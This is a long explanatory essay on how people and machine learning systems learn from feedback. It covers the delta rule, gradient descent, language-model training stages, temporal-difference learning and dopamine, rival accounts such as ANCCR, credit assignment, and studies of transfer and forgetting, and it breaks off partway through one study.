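# How people and machine learning systems change in response to feedback

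## What feedback changes in a person and in a model

Feedback is any signal about how good or accurate an output or action was. A child who burns a finger on a stove gets feedback, and so does a pupil whose teacher marks a sum wrong. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets it during training, when a computer compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word. The lasting changes from feedback happen in a person's brain, largely in the connections between nerve cells, and in a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs.

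Psychology and computer science have borrowed from each other on this subject for decades, and at least one equation appears in both fields almost unchanged. How much the shared equation means is harder to judge, and depends partly on which period of a person's life one compares with which period of a model's history.

### Fixed programs and adaptive learners

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. If the house is cold every morning at seven, the thermostat will not start the boiler earlier the next day, because it is a fixed program, a system whose responses are set in advance and stay the same whatever their results. A reflex is the biological version. For example, a person's pupils narrow in bright light without any prior experience. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on how people teach each other with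 reward and punishment, gives a stranger example, the koala, which eats eucalyptus leaves attached to a branch but ignores the same leaves on a flat surface.

An adaptive learner responds differently to the same situation because of what happened earlier. This is easy to confuse with merely reacting. In *The New Associationism*, a philosopher's draft on what AI suggests about human learning, Rothschild (2026) notes that a word processor "learns" in a loose sense when the user picks a new font, since it takes in data and acts on it, but its programmers wrote that response beforehand. Statistical learning, as Rothschild uses the term, draws on a large pool of data and can lead to a wide, usually continuous, range of responses.

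The distinction between fixed and adaptive behaviour does not separate machines from people. People have innate responses as well as learned ones. Ho and colleagues explain that an animal would have both because evolution can settle a behaviour in advance only if the best behaviour stays the same across generations. The koala's food supply is that stable. Most foraging conditions are less stable, because forests burn, herds migrate and ponds dry up within a lifetime.

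A machine learning system can also be fixed in one respect and adaptive in another. Suppose a company trains a language model, freezes its weights and puts it online. If a user types that strawberry goes with red and banana with yellow, and then asks about plum, the model will often answer with a colour, having picked up the task from two examples. The model is still a fixed function from input text to output text, but its input is the whole conversation so far, including any corrections. Its answer to a question can therefore change when the user asks it again.

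### Reward and value

To learn from outcomes, a learner needs something that marks them as good or bad. Ho and colleagues distinguish reward, which is the immediate signal, from value, which is the learned estimate of future reward. Evolution may have made honey rewarding in itself because it is rich in calories, and bee stings aversive because they cause swelling and infection. A person who likes honey can then learn to value walking to a particular grocery aisle because the honey is there.

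A change in the world can alter values without altering rewards. If a person's local shop stops selling honey, the value of going there drops, but honey tastes as sweet as before. Values also have to be consistent with one another. If reaching into a jar is the only way to get the honey, it would be incoherent to put a high value on opening the jar and a low value on reaching in, because the value of opening it derives from the value of reaching in. Rewards don't have to be consistent in this way. For example, someone who cannot digest lactose may find mint ice cream delicious and then feel sick.

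This adaptive learner has a fixed part. In the simplest machine version, that part is a programmer's rule for what earns a point, and the system estimates which actions lead to points.

### The delta rule

The simplest formula for changing such an estimate is the delta rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the current estimate, r is the reward received, and the arrow means that the new value replaces the old V. The prediction error, r − V, is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one error moves the estimate.

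Suppose a person knows nothing about an unmarked jar, so V = 0, and finds honey in it every time, so r = 1. Let α = 0.2.

| Opening | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

Each opening closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so learning starts fast and slows down. After n openings the estimate is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.89 after ten. If the fourth jar were empty, the error would be −0.488 and the estimate would fall to about 0.39. The learner expects whatever happened last if α = 1 and never learns if α = 0.

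In psychology, the rule goes back to a model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls the Rescorla-Wagner model the cornerstone of modern associative learning theory but says it has crucial shortcomings. Researchers still fit it to human choices. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, for example, estimated separate learning rates for stable and volatile phases of a task, and also for what participants had experienced directly and what they had inferred from a recommendation.

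Letting α vary like this fixes a weakness. *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* notes that a model with a constant learning rate cannot switch between slow and rapid learning. People do switch, so one bad oyster can put someone off oysters for years, whereas a rule with α = 0.2 would move the estimate by only a fifth of the gap.

### The gradient step

To train a neural network, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. They then work out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. A gradient step changes all the weights slightly at once, in the direction that most reduces the loss. Training consists of a very large number of these steps.

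The delta rule is a gradient step in miniature. Treat V as the only adjustable number and let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(r − V)²

The slope of L with respect to V is −(r − V). (The half is there only to cancel the 2 that comes down from the square.) To reduce the loss, move V against the slope by α times its size:

V ← V − α × [−(r − V)] = V + α(r − V)

This is the delta rule again. In the honey example the loss goes from 0.5 to 0.32, then to about 0.20 and 0.13.

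*Synchrony can destabilize reward-sensitive networks* gives the rule for a single model neuron that adds up several inputs, each multiplied by a weight, to get one prediction. A gradient step on the squared error changes the weight of every input that was present, using the same total error for each. Suppose a tone and a light both come before a reward of 1, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. After one trial each weight is 0.2, so the joint prediction is 0.4 and the next error is 0.6, rather than the 0.8 it would be with only one input. If the light alone already predicts the reward perfectly, a tone added later gains no weight because the error is zero.

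Deep networks have many layers of weights between input and output, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* gives a small example. Its two-layer network predicts reward, and the loss is half the squared prediction error. The changes in both layers are proportional to the same prediction error, but each weight has its own multiplier, which depends on the stimulus and on the strength of the connection in the other layer along the same path.

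Rothschild quotes Rescorla writing in 1988 that the delta rule used by neural network researchers was "virtually identical" to the model he had built with Wagner. This is good evidence that error correction is a useful description of both kinds of learner, but much weaker evidence about the mechanism. When psychologists fit V to a person's choices, they get a single number that summarises behaviour, and many different brain processes could produce that behaviour. Rothschild grants that AI systems use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation. The recordings of dopamine neurons are the best-known attempt to find the error term r − V in living tissue.

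### How developers train a language model

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, and the feedback differs from one stage to the next.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network starts with weights that are close to random. It receives a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The token that actually comes next is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so the loss is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The network computes each probability from a score, and a gradient step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. This is again outcome minus expectation, where the outcome is 1 for the token that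 came next and 0 for the others. Rothschild finds it surprising that such a simple task produces so many abilities, including translation and summarising.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not yet the same as answering questions helpfully. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually begins with imitation. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to predict them. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a blogger's notes on a podcast, describes how this works for models that operate a computer. People record themselves doing tasks, and the model learns to output their actions as text, such as a command to click at a certain point on the screen. Other software then carries out the command. The calculation can be the same as in pretraining, but applied to different text.

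The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a score for them. Scores for tone or helpfulness are based on human ratings, commonly through a second network that developers have trained to predict what raters prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer directly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the basic procedure in a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. It learns nothing until that solution is graded, and the grade then becomes the training signal for every step, good or bad.

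A value estimate could shorten the wait for feedback. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, and a model that could judge a line of reasoning hopeless after a thousand steps could learn from it at that point. Sutskever said that value functions did not play a very prominent role in practice at the time, though he expected them to. He also suspects that emotions, shaped by evolution, partly serve this purpose in people. He remembered reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and still did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a person's sense that something is going badly might come from emotions.

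These stages use two kinds of feedback. In pretraining and imitation, feedback gives the correct answer regardless of what the model guessed. In reinforcement learning, feedback rates the attempt but doesn't show whether another would have been better, so the learner has to try alternatives. A parent gives the first kind by slowly tying a child's shoelace as a demonstration, and the second by saying "nearly!" after the child tries.

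Researchers disagree about whether people learn mostly from correct answers or through reinforcement. Rothschild quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that learning from correct answers does not happen in nature, since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that nature doesn't supply ready-made labels, but replies that a brain which constantly predicts its next sensation gets the correct answer a moment later, without needing a teacher. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that people seem to use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for problem-solving.

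### In-weight and in-context learning

All the stages above change the weights. This is in-weight learning, and it lasts after a conversation ends. In-context learning, as in the strawberry and banana example, changes behaviour through what is in the current input and leaves the weights unchanged. If the user opens a new conversation the next day, the pairing of fruits and colours is gone, unless other software saved it and puts it back into the input.

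Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, studied both kinds in one small network. Each of the 64 items in the task combined two features with eight possible values each, like the length and tilt of a line. The network received 32 items labeled with one of two categories and had to sort the rest. In one version, a single feature decided the category (short lines in A, long ones in B). In the other, the boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered and no short rule could separate the categories.

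A network with random weights could not use the 32 examples in its input and learned the task only through gradient steps. The researchers then trained a network on many different one-feature sorting tasks, froze its weights and gave it new tasks. This network could infer a new rule from the examples alone, though it struggled with the diagonal version. Its ability to learn in context therefore came from earlier changes to its weights and depended on the tasks it had been trained on.

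When the researchers let the weights change again, the two kinds of learning interfered with each other. Where in-context learning solved the task, there were few errors, so the gradient steps changed the weights little. Where it failed, the errors were large and the weights changed a lot, which meant new learning could overwrite old. Russin and colleagues see a parallel in people. Holding a rule in working memory, the small store of things a person has in mind at one moment, helps people succeed quickly, but it also reduces the prediction errors that drive slower learning, so they retain less.

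Karpathy uses the same comparison. He calls what is in the weights a hazy recollection of the training text, and likens the current input to working memory. A model asked about a book will give a roughly right answer, and a much better one if the chapter is pasted in. Patel offered a rough calculation of the difference. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. While running, it keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token of the current input, roughly 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage space, not what the model has learned from a token, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the model retains more about each token of its input than about each token of its training text.

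The mechanism of in-context learning is unsettled. Patel supposed that it differs from gradient descent. Karpathy was less sure, because researchers have shown that a network can carry out something like small gradient steps in its internal activity without changing its weights.

### Matching the timescales

People and models both change on several timescales, and each has its own kind of memory.

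| Timescale | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | Evolution: selection changes the genes, and with them reflexes, innate rewards and ways of learning | Design: developers try out network structures and training methods and keep the ones that score well |
| Middle | A lifetime: experience changes connections in the brain | Training: gradient steps change the weights |
| Shortest | A single episode: working memory holds what is relevant now | A conversation: the input grows and the weights stay as they are |

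Some researchers treat the human and machine entries in each row as counterparts. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that a process akin to natural selection has shaped today's language models. They estimate that laboratories have tested millions of models, judged them on standard tests and built on the best performers. The structure that survives this process has biases before any training. Chemla and Nefdt cite an experiment in which different kinds of network received the same ambiguous examples, and some settled on a hierarchical pattern and others on a linear one. They conclude that a model's success at learning language is little evidence of whether children need an innate bias for it, because developers selected the model for that success.

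Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, describe standard networks in nearly opposite terms, as the product of one large training run with no inherited constraints. The two descriptions are compatible because a new standard network inherits its predecessors' design but not their weights. Kotar and Tuckute gave a language model a larger inheritance, a pattern of connections from an outer, evolution-like loop. They then trained it on 100 million tokens, an amount they consider closer to what a developing person encounters. In this work, which they call preliminary, the model did as well as or better than two closely matched models without that inheritance.

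The middle row is more difficult because pretraining has two rival counterparts. One is childhood. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022) trained a network by gradient descent and, at various points in training, tested its grasp of physical events with methods from developmental psychology. The network's progress followed the course of children's understanding. But two systems can pass the same milestones for different reasons, perhaps because some facts about objects are harder to learn than others. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues more generally that such resemblances are correlational and do not establish a shared mechanism. It adds that children and models differ in the amount, kind and order of the data they get.

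*Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from random weights may resemble simulating evolution more than an adult learning a new concept, since no adult starts from nothing. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". His example is a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. That ability evolved, and pretraining is the practical way developers have found to give a network a comparable starting point.

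Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of acquiring knowledge and very little of the knowledge itself. Pretraining, by contrast, fills a model with facts. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining also builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep the machinery. On this account, pretraining resembles evolution because it makes later learning possible, but it also resembles childhood, or at least schooling, because it supplies knowledge. Patel put both comparisons to Sutskever, who found some truth in each but had already said, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." Sutskever observed that a fifteen-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it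 more deeply.

How quickly a model seems to learn depends on whether pretraining is compared to childhood or to evolution. If pretraining is like childhood, its trillions of tokens should be compared with the words a child hears, and the model looks like a very slow learner. If it is like evolution, the child's learning should instead be compared with what the model learns from the handful of examples a user types into a conversation, and the model looks quick. The claim that developers can bring up an AI like a child also depends on which stage of training counts as the upbringing.

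Small experiments need the same care. A volunteer who sorts lines into categories for an hour has a brain shaped by evolution and trained by decades of other tasks. In the study by Russin and colleagues, the network with random weights had only its design, and it learned nothing from 32 examples in its input. The network with earlier training on similar tasks could learn from them at once, so it is the fairer comparison for the volunteer.

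## Learning from prediction errors: dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Rewards usually come some time after the events that predict them, but the delta rule treats a trial as a single moment, so it cannot pass value back to those earlier events. Temporal-difference (TD) learning passes value back by comparing each prediction with the next one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought it into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The strongest case that brains and machines share a learning mechanism also comes from TD learning, because neurons that release the chemical dopamine appear to broadcast its error term.

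### The temporal-difference error

The error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's current situation, s′ is the next one, and r is any reward received in between. V(s) is the estimate of all the reward still to come from s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. After each step the learner adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate. If nothing follows s, V(s′) is 0 and the formula reduces to the delta rule.

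The new term, γV(s′), is the discounted estimate of the next situation's value. TD learning uses it in place of the rewards that come after the next step, so the learner doesn't have to wait for all of them while remembering which estimates to correct. This is reasonable because, when the estimates are correct, the value of a situation equals, on average, the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. A persistent mismatch means that at least one estimate is wrong.

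Suppose a light comes on, a delay follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with V(light) and V(delay) both starting at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the situation before it keeps a value of 0. Each trial has three errors: V(light) when the light appears, V(delay) − V(light) when the delay begins, and 1 − V(delay) when the juice arrives.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the start of the delay | Error at the juice |
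|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On trial 1, only the juice is a surprise, and it raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On trial 2, the start of the delay is therefore better than expected, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. By trial 10, nearly all of the error comes at the light. The errors on each trial add up to 1, the size of the reward, so learning moves the error earlier without changing its total. If the juice fails to arrive on trial 11, the error when it was due is about −1.

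The same calculation helps with choosing actions. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later. But if it has learned a value for each position, the value drops right after the turn, so the rat can learn from the mistake at once.

### Dopamine recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this algorithm with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, even though no cue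 marked that moment.

These three results match the first row, the last row and the missing drop in the example above. The dip is the most impressive, because a neuron that only responded to pleasant events would not be expected to fall silent when nothing happened. In related experiments, juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back. Data on how animals learn inspired Sutton and Barto's theory, so the fit is less surprising than it would be for a theory from pure engineering. But those data were about behaviour, and the theory turned out to match the activity of individual neurons.

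The responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons and were similar for apple and for juice. Air puffs to the hand did not cause the same bursts. For their model to learn when the juice is due, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that a light sets off a separate internal signal for every time step after it, each with its own weight. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain does this.

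The theory nevertheless became standard. *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (Schultz, 2016) attributed this kind of error signal to most midbrain dopamine cells in people, monkeys and rodents. By then, AI researchers had developed a version of TD learning that led to a new prediction about the brain.

Ordinary TD learning estimates one number, the average future reward. Distributional TD learning uses many predictors that differ in how far they move after good and bad surprises. If juice worth 1 arrives half of the time, a predictor that moves equally far either way settles at 0.5. One that moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative error of the same size settles at 0.75, where a positive error of 0.25, counted three times, balances a negative error of 0.75. One with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Together, such predictors describe the whole range of possible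 rewards. In deep learning systems, using distributional TD learning can improve performance by a factor of two or more.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the same spread in earlier recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received a random amount of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The neurons switched from a dip to a burst at different amounts, whereas they would all have switched at about the same amount if they used the same average. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons significantly above baseline and pushed 10 significantly below it. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the switching point in one half of a neuron's data predicted the point in the other half, and both kinds of neuron were found in a single mouse.

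In a second task, with five other mice, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% odour more as they did to the 90% odour, and 9 were significantly pessimistic, responding more as they did to the 10% odour. Chance alone would produce about 3 such neurons in total. The first task also showed that neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones had higher switching points, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later found a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

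This seems to me more than a loose analogy, because an engineering idea correctly predicted a pattern that researchers had mostly treated as measurement noise.

 The cause of the differences between neurons is still an open question.

### The retrospective challenge

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that the standard experiments could not distinguish TD learning from a rival. A TD learner estimates how often reward follows a cue, but an animal could instead learn how often the cue came before a reward. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water, and gets ten more drops without a tone. The forward probability is 1 because reward follows every tone, while the backward probability is 0.5 because a tone came before only half of the rewards. Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing probabilities, converts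 the backward probability into the forward one: 0.5 × 20 rewards ÷ 10 tones = 1.

Looking back requires less work, because rewards are rarer than the sights and sounds that might predict them. Jeong and colleagues built this idea into a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), in which dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth learning. Simulations of the model reproduce many of the classical results, so the group designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different outcomes. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region where most researchers expected to find the error signal.

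In the simplest test, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD account predicts that the dopamine response will be largest for the first drops, which are the most surprising, and will shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there, but the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth probably wasn't due to their learning to like sugar.

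In other tests, mice heard a tone and received sugar water three seconds later. The dopamine response to the tone had reached its peak by the time the mice began to lick in anticipation, whereas TD learning predicts a close link between the two. When the researchers permanently extended the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but the response to the tone barely changed, and dopamine did not dip at three seconds, when the sugar water used to arrive. When the researchers stopped giving sugar water, the mice stopped licking, but the tone continued to trigger dopamine release well afterwards.

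These results count against the usual versions of TD learning, but it is less clear how far they count against the whole family of TD models. Several of the predictions depend on how the model divides time into situations, which Schultz and colleagues had to assume. A defender can change that assumption, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

Qian and colleagues responded by adding extra rewards to a task where a cue already predicted reward. The extra rewards weakened the response to that cue more when they came without a cue than when a different cue came before them. A learner that looks back from rewards to earlier cues should treat the two cases alike, since the original cue precedes none of the extra rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends ANCCR, argues that it is premature to count this result against retrospective learning. If mice partly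 treat two cues for the same reward as one, the extra rewards that follow the different cue partly count as following the original cue, so the old association weakens less. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption, as defenders of TD learning also do.

The newest recordings, from the same laboratory as the eleven tests, concern the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone before giving them sugar water. Mice with about a minute between trials needed 94 pairings on average to learn, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half of training, and having about ten times as many pairings did not help the first group learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern,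 emerging after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

The controls make simpler explanations unlikely. Mice that had only six pairings a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, even if they then spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus. Extra tones between widely spaced rewards did not slow learning. The proportional rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes but not for gaps of an hour, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials and the mice needed 3.6.

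ANCCR implies such a rule because it updates its associations only at rewards, so with fewer updates it has to learn more from each one to cover the same stretch of past experience. TD learning leaves α as a free parameter. Burke and colleagues' best ordinary TD model fitted the behaviour badly, scoring 445.5 against 347.2 for ANCCR (lower is better). When they tied α to the gap between rewards by hand, the TD model's score improved to 352.7. The result is therefore strong evidence against a fixed learning rate but much weaker evidence against prediction errors.

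A third account comes from Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), who found in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that behaviour followed the amount of information a cue gave about when the reward would come. Dopamine often seems to behave like a TD error, but its exact meaning is in dispute.

### Which connections should change

Even if dopamine does carry δ, the match with a neural network is incomplete. The signal is roughly one number that reaches large parts of the brain, and it does not specify which of billions of connections should change. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal that cannot tell which stimulus caused the change in the signal may learn the wrong thing, such as to approach food when it is thirsty. Working out which parts of a system are responsible for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

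In an example network with three connections, a light activates one middle unit, which predicts a tone and a drop of juice. All three weights are 1, so the light leads to a prediction of 1 for each. Then the loudspeaker breaks, and the juice arrives without the tone. The tone error is −1 and the juice error is 0. The learning rate is 0.2.

If every connection receives only the total error of −1, all three weights fall to 0.8. The next time the light comes on, the predictions for juice and tone are both 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the juice prediction has fallen as much as the tone prediction, even though the juice came.

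Backpropagation gives each connection its own error. The weight from the middle unit to the tone falls to 0.8, and the weight to the juice stays at 1 because the juice error was 0. The algorithm calculates the middle unit's error by multiplying each output's error by the weight leading to that output and adding the results: (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = −1. The weight from the light therefore also falls to 0.8. The next predictions are 0.64 for the tone and 0.8 for the juice. In a deep network, the algorithm repeats this step layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

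Brains may not be able to do backpropagation. The calculation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, but a typical chemical synapse, the junction between two neurons, transmits mainly in one direction. A second set of connections could carry the errors back, but their strengths would have to match those of the first set and keep matching as those changed. Lillicrap and colleagues argued in 2020 that the brain's feedback connections might still achieve something close to backpropagation. They proposed that feedback alters the activity of neurons, and that the differences in activity stand in for the errors.

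Backpropagation changes the weights first, which changes the activity the next time. Another proposal, which Song and colleagues called prospective configuration in 2024, reverses this order. The activity first settles into a pattern that fits the outcome, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to reach. In the small network, suppose that the middle unit settles at ⅔, where the sum of its squared mismatches with the light, the tone and the juice is smallest. Its activity is then too low to predict the juice fully, so the weight to the juice rises slightly while the other two fall.

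| What guides the change | Next prediction of the tone | Next prediction of the juice |
|---|---|---|
| One error for all connections | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Activity that settles first | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The settling network unlearns the tone more slowly, but it damages the juice prediction much less for the same amount of unlearning. Backpropagation therefore predicts that losing the tone will noticeably weaken the expectation of juice in an animal in this position, while prospective configuration predicts that the expectation will hardly weaken.

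de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, use the same order of events in artificial networks. Signals that push for new learning compete with signals that protect old learning while the activity settles, and only then do the weights change. The method did better than comparable ones on standard tests in which a network learns several tasks in turn. This makes the approach more credible as a way of learning, but it is not evidence that neurons use it.

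### How large a step to take

A higher learning rate lets a learner adapt faster but makes its estimates noisier, so the best rate is higher in less stable environments. Suppose an option gives a reward 80% of the time, and a learner estimates this probability with the delta rule. Because of chance, the estimate typically strays about 0.09 from the true value with α = 0.1 and about 0.23 with α = 0.5. If the probability suddenly changes, the slower learner needs about seven trials to close half of the gap, while the faster one needs a single trial.

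Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that volunteers had higher learning rates when the better of two options kept switching than when it stayed the same. To adjust their learning rates this way, people have to estimate both how good an option is and how quickly its value changes.

Psychologists have proposed other influences on the learning rate. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on therapy for autism and related conditions, describes two conflicting theories of attention. One holds that people learn faster about a signal that has proved reliable, and the other that they learn faster about a signal whose consequences are still uncertain. Burke and colleagues found in mice that the time between rewards also influences the rate.

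Engineers mostly choose the step size to make training stable and let it converge. Dabney and colleagues, for instance, simulated neurons in the water-amount task with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.02 and ran 25,000 updates so that the values would settle with little error. For large language models, engineers commonly raise the step size over a short warm-up and then lower it on a schedule. Widely used optimisers such as Adam also adjust the step for each weight, taking larger steps where recent gradients agree in direction and smaller ones where they keep changing sign.

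This partly resembles what people do, since a run of errors in the same direction is also a good sign that the world has changed. But the learning-rate schedule applied on top of it depends on how far training has progressed, not on how stable the world is. Once the developers freeze the weights, the learning rate is zero, no matter how much the world changes.

### Associationism and supervised learning

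Rothschild and Sutton disagree about what this implies about the mind. In 2025 Sutton denied that supervised learning, which is learning from correct answers (labels), happens in nature. Rothschild accepts that nature supplies no labels, but argues that having a target for each guess matters more than having a label to provide it.

Training targets can come from many places. An image generator learns to predict the noise that a program has added, in a known amount, to pictures. Chess is harder, because a win or loss at the end doesn't show which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning solves this by training the system to predict how promising a position is, using later estimates or the final result as the target. Rothschild therefore sees supervised learning as a component of reinforcement learning, not its opposite.

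One objection is that a definition of "supervised" this broad could cover almost any learning. Rothschild replies that finding a version of a problem that networks can solve is a real achievement, and that for some problems nobody has managed it. For example, general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving objects without specially built help, however much data they get.

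Rothschild argues from the success of this one method for a modest form of associationism, the view that the mind learns by forming and adjusting links in response to experience. He thinks AI supports the associationist ideas that the same learning rule works across very different subjects and that learning proceeds by small corrections of error. He also thinks AI weakens the old objection that such a rule is too simple to produce structured thought.

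His claim applies only if AI systems are useful models of human learning, which he leaves to experiments. Neural networks owe much of their success to architectures that no associationist imagined, and the way a trained model works through a problem looks more like reasoning than conditioning. A shared learning rule also doesn't rule out innate biases, such as those about number or space.

Rothschild's draft understates how much the dopamine dispute affects this argument. He cites the match with TD learning as evidence that brains make their own targets, but rival accounts such as ANCCR cast doubt on that match. They weaken the case for associationism less, because ANCCR still learns links between cues and rewards and updates its estimates with a learning rate. If ANCCR is right, animals learn by association, but dopamine does not carry the error that TD learning requires.

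The disagreement with Sutton is partly about words. When the value of the delay corrects the value of the light, Rothschild calls the delay's value a target, while Sutton calls the process reinforcement learning. The rest is a factual question about how brains do credit assignment. A squirrel that misjudges a branch gets one signal about how well the jump went, but it also sees and feels where it landed. If its brain uses those details to correct particular connections, something close to supervised learning does happen in nature.

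## Learning a second task and returning to the first

When a brain or a neural network learns from an error, it may change connections that already store something learned earlier. A person who learns French and then Italian may start putting Italian words into French sentences, which psychologists call retroactive interference. The problem is more severe in neural networks. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses most of its ability at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

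In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and neural networks the same tasks in the same order. They were testing whether networks overwrite what they know while people add to it, which many writers treat as a basic difference between people and machines.

### Six plants on a ring

The experiment ran online and took about 35 minutes. Participants saw imaginary plants and placed each one on a ring that represented a planet. Each plant had a summer location and a winter location. In task A, the angle from the first to the second was the same for all six plants, for example 120° clockwise. Participants could therefore memorise all twelve locations, or memorise six and learn the rule.

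Participants always gave a plant's summer location first, saw the right answer, and then gave its winter location. Anyone who knew the rule could work out the winter location from the summer feedback. The researchers never revealed one plant's winter location, to see whether people would apply the rule.

After 120 trials of task A, people did 120 trials of task B, which introduced six new plants without announcement. The rule stayed the same for 103 people, shifted by 30° for 101, and shifted by 180° for another 101. The original plants then returned for a final 120 trials. People received feedback only for summer, so their winter answers showed which rule they were now using.

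Each person was paired with a neural network that received the same plants in the same order with the same feedback. The network had one input for each of the 12 plants, a middle layer of 50 units, and four outputs for the coordinates of the two locations. It learned by gradient steps, and the researchers did not reset its weights between tasks.

Transfer is how much earlier learning helps later learning. Holton and colleagues measured it as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. Accuracy runs from 1 for a perfect answer to 0 for the opposite side of the ring, so an error of 30° lowers it by 0.17. The networks applied the old rule to the new plants, so their accuracy hardly fell when the rule stayed the same, fell by 0.17 when it shifted by 30°, and fell by more than 0.9 when it shifted by 180°. People's losses followed the same order, but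 the 180° group lost only about 0.24 more than the same-rule group. Their errors were spread around the ring, so most people were not just applying the old rule.

Geometry explains part of this result, because anyone who keeps using a rule that is 30° off will be nearly right. But the networks also learned the similar task faster. Their error fell immediately, whereas with the 180° shift it stayed flat for a while before falling.

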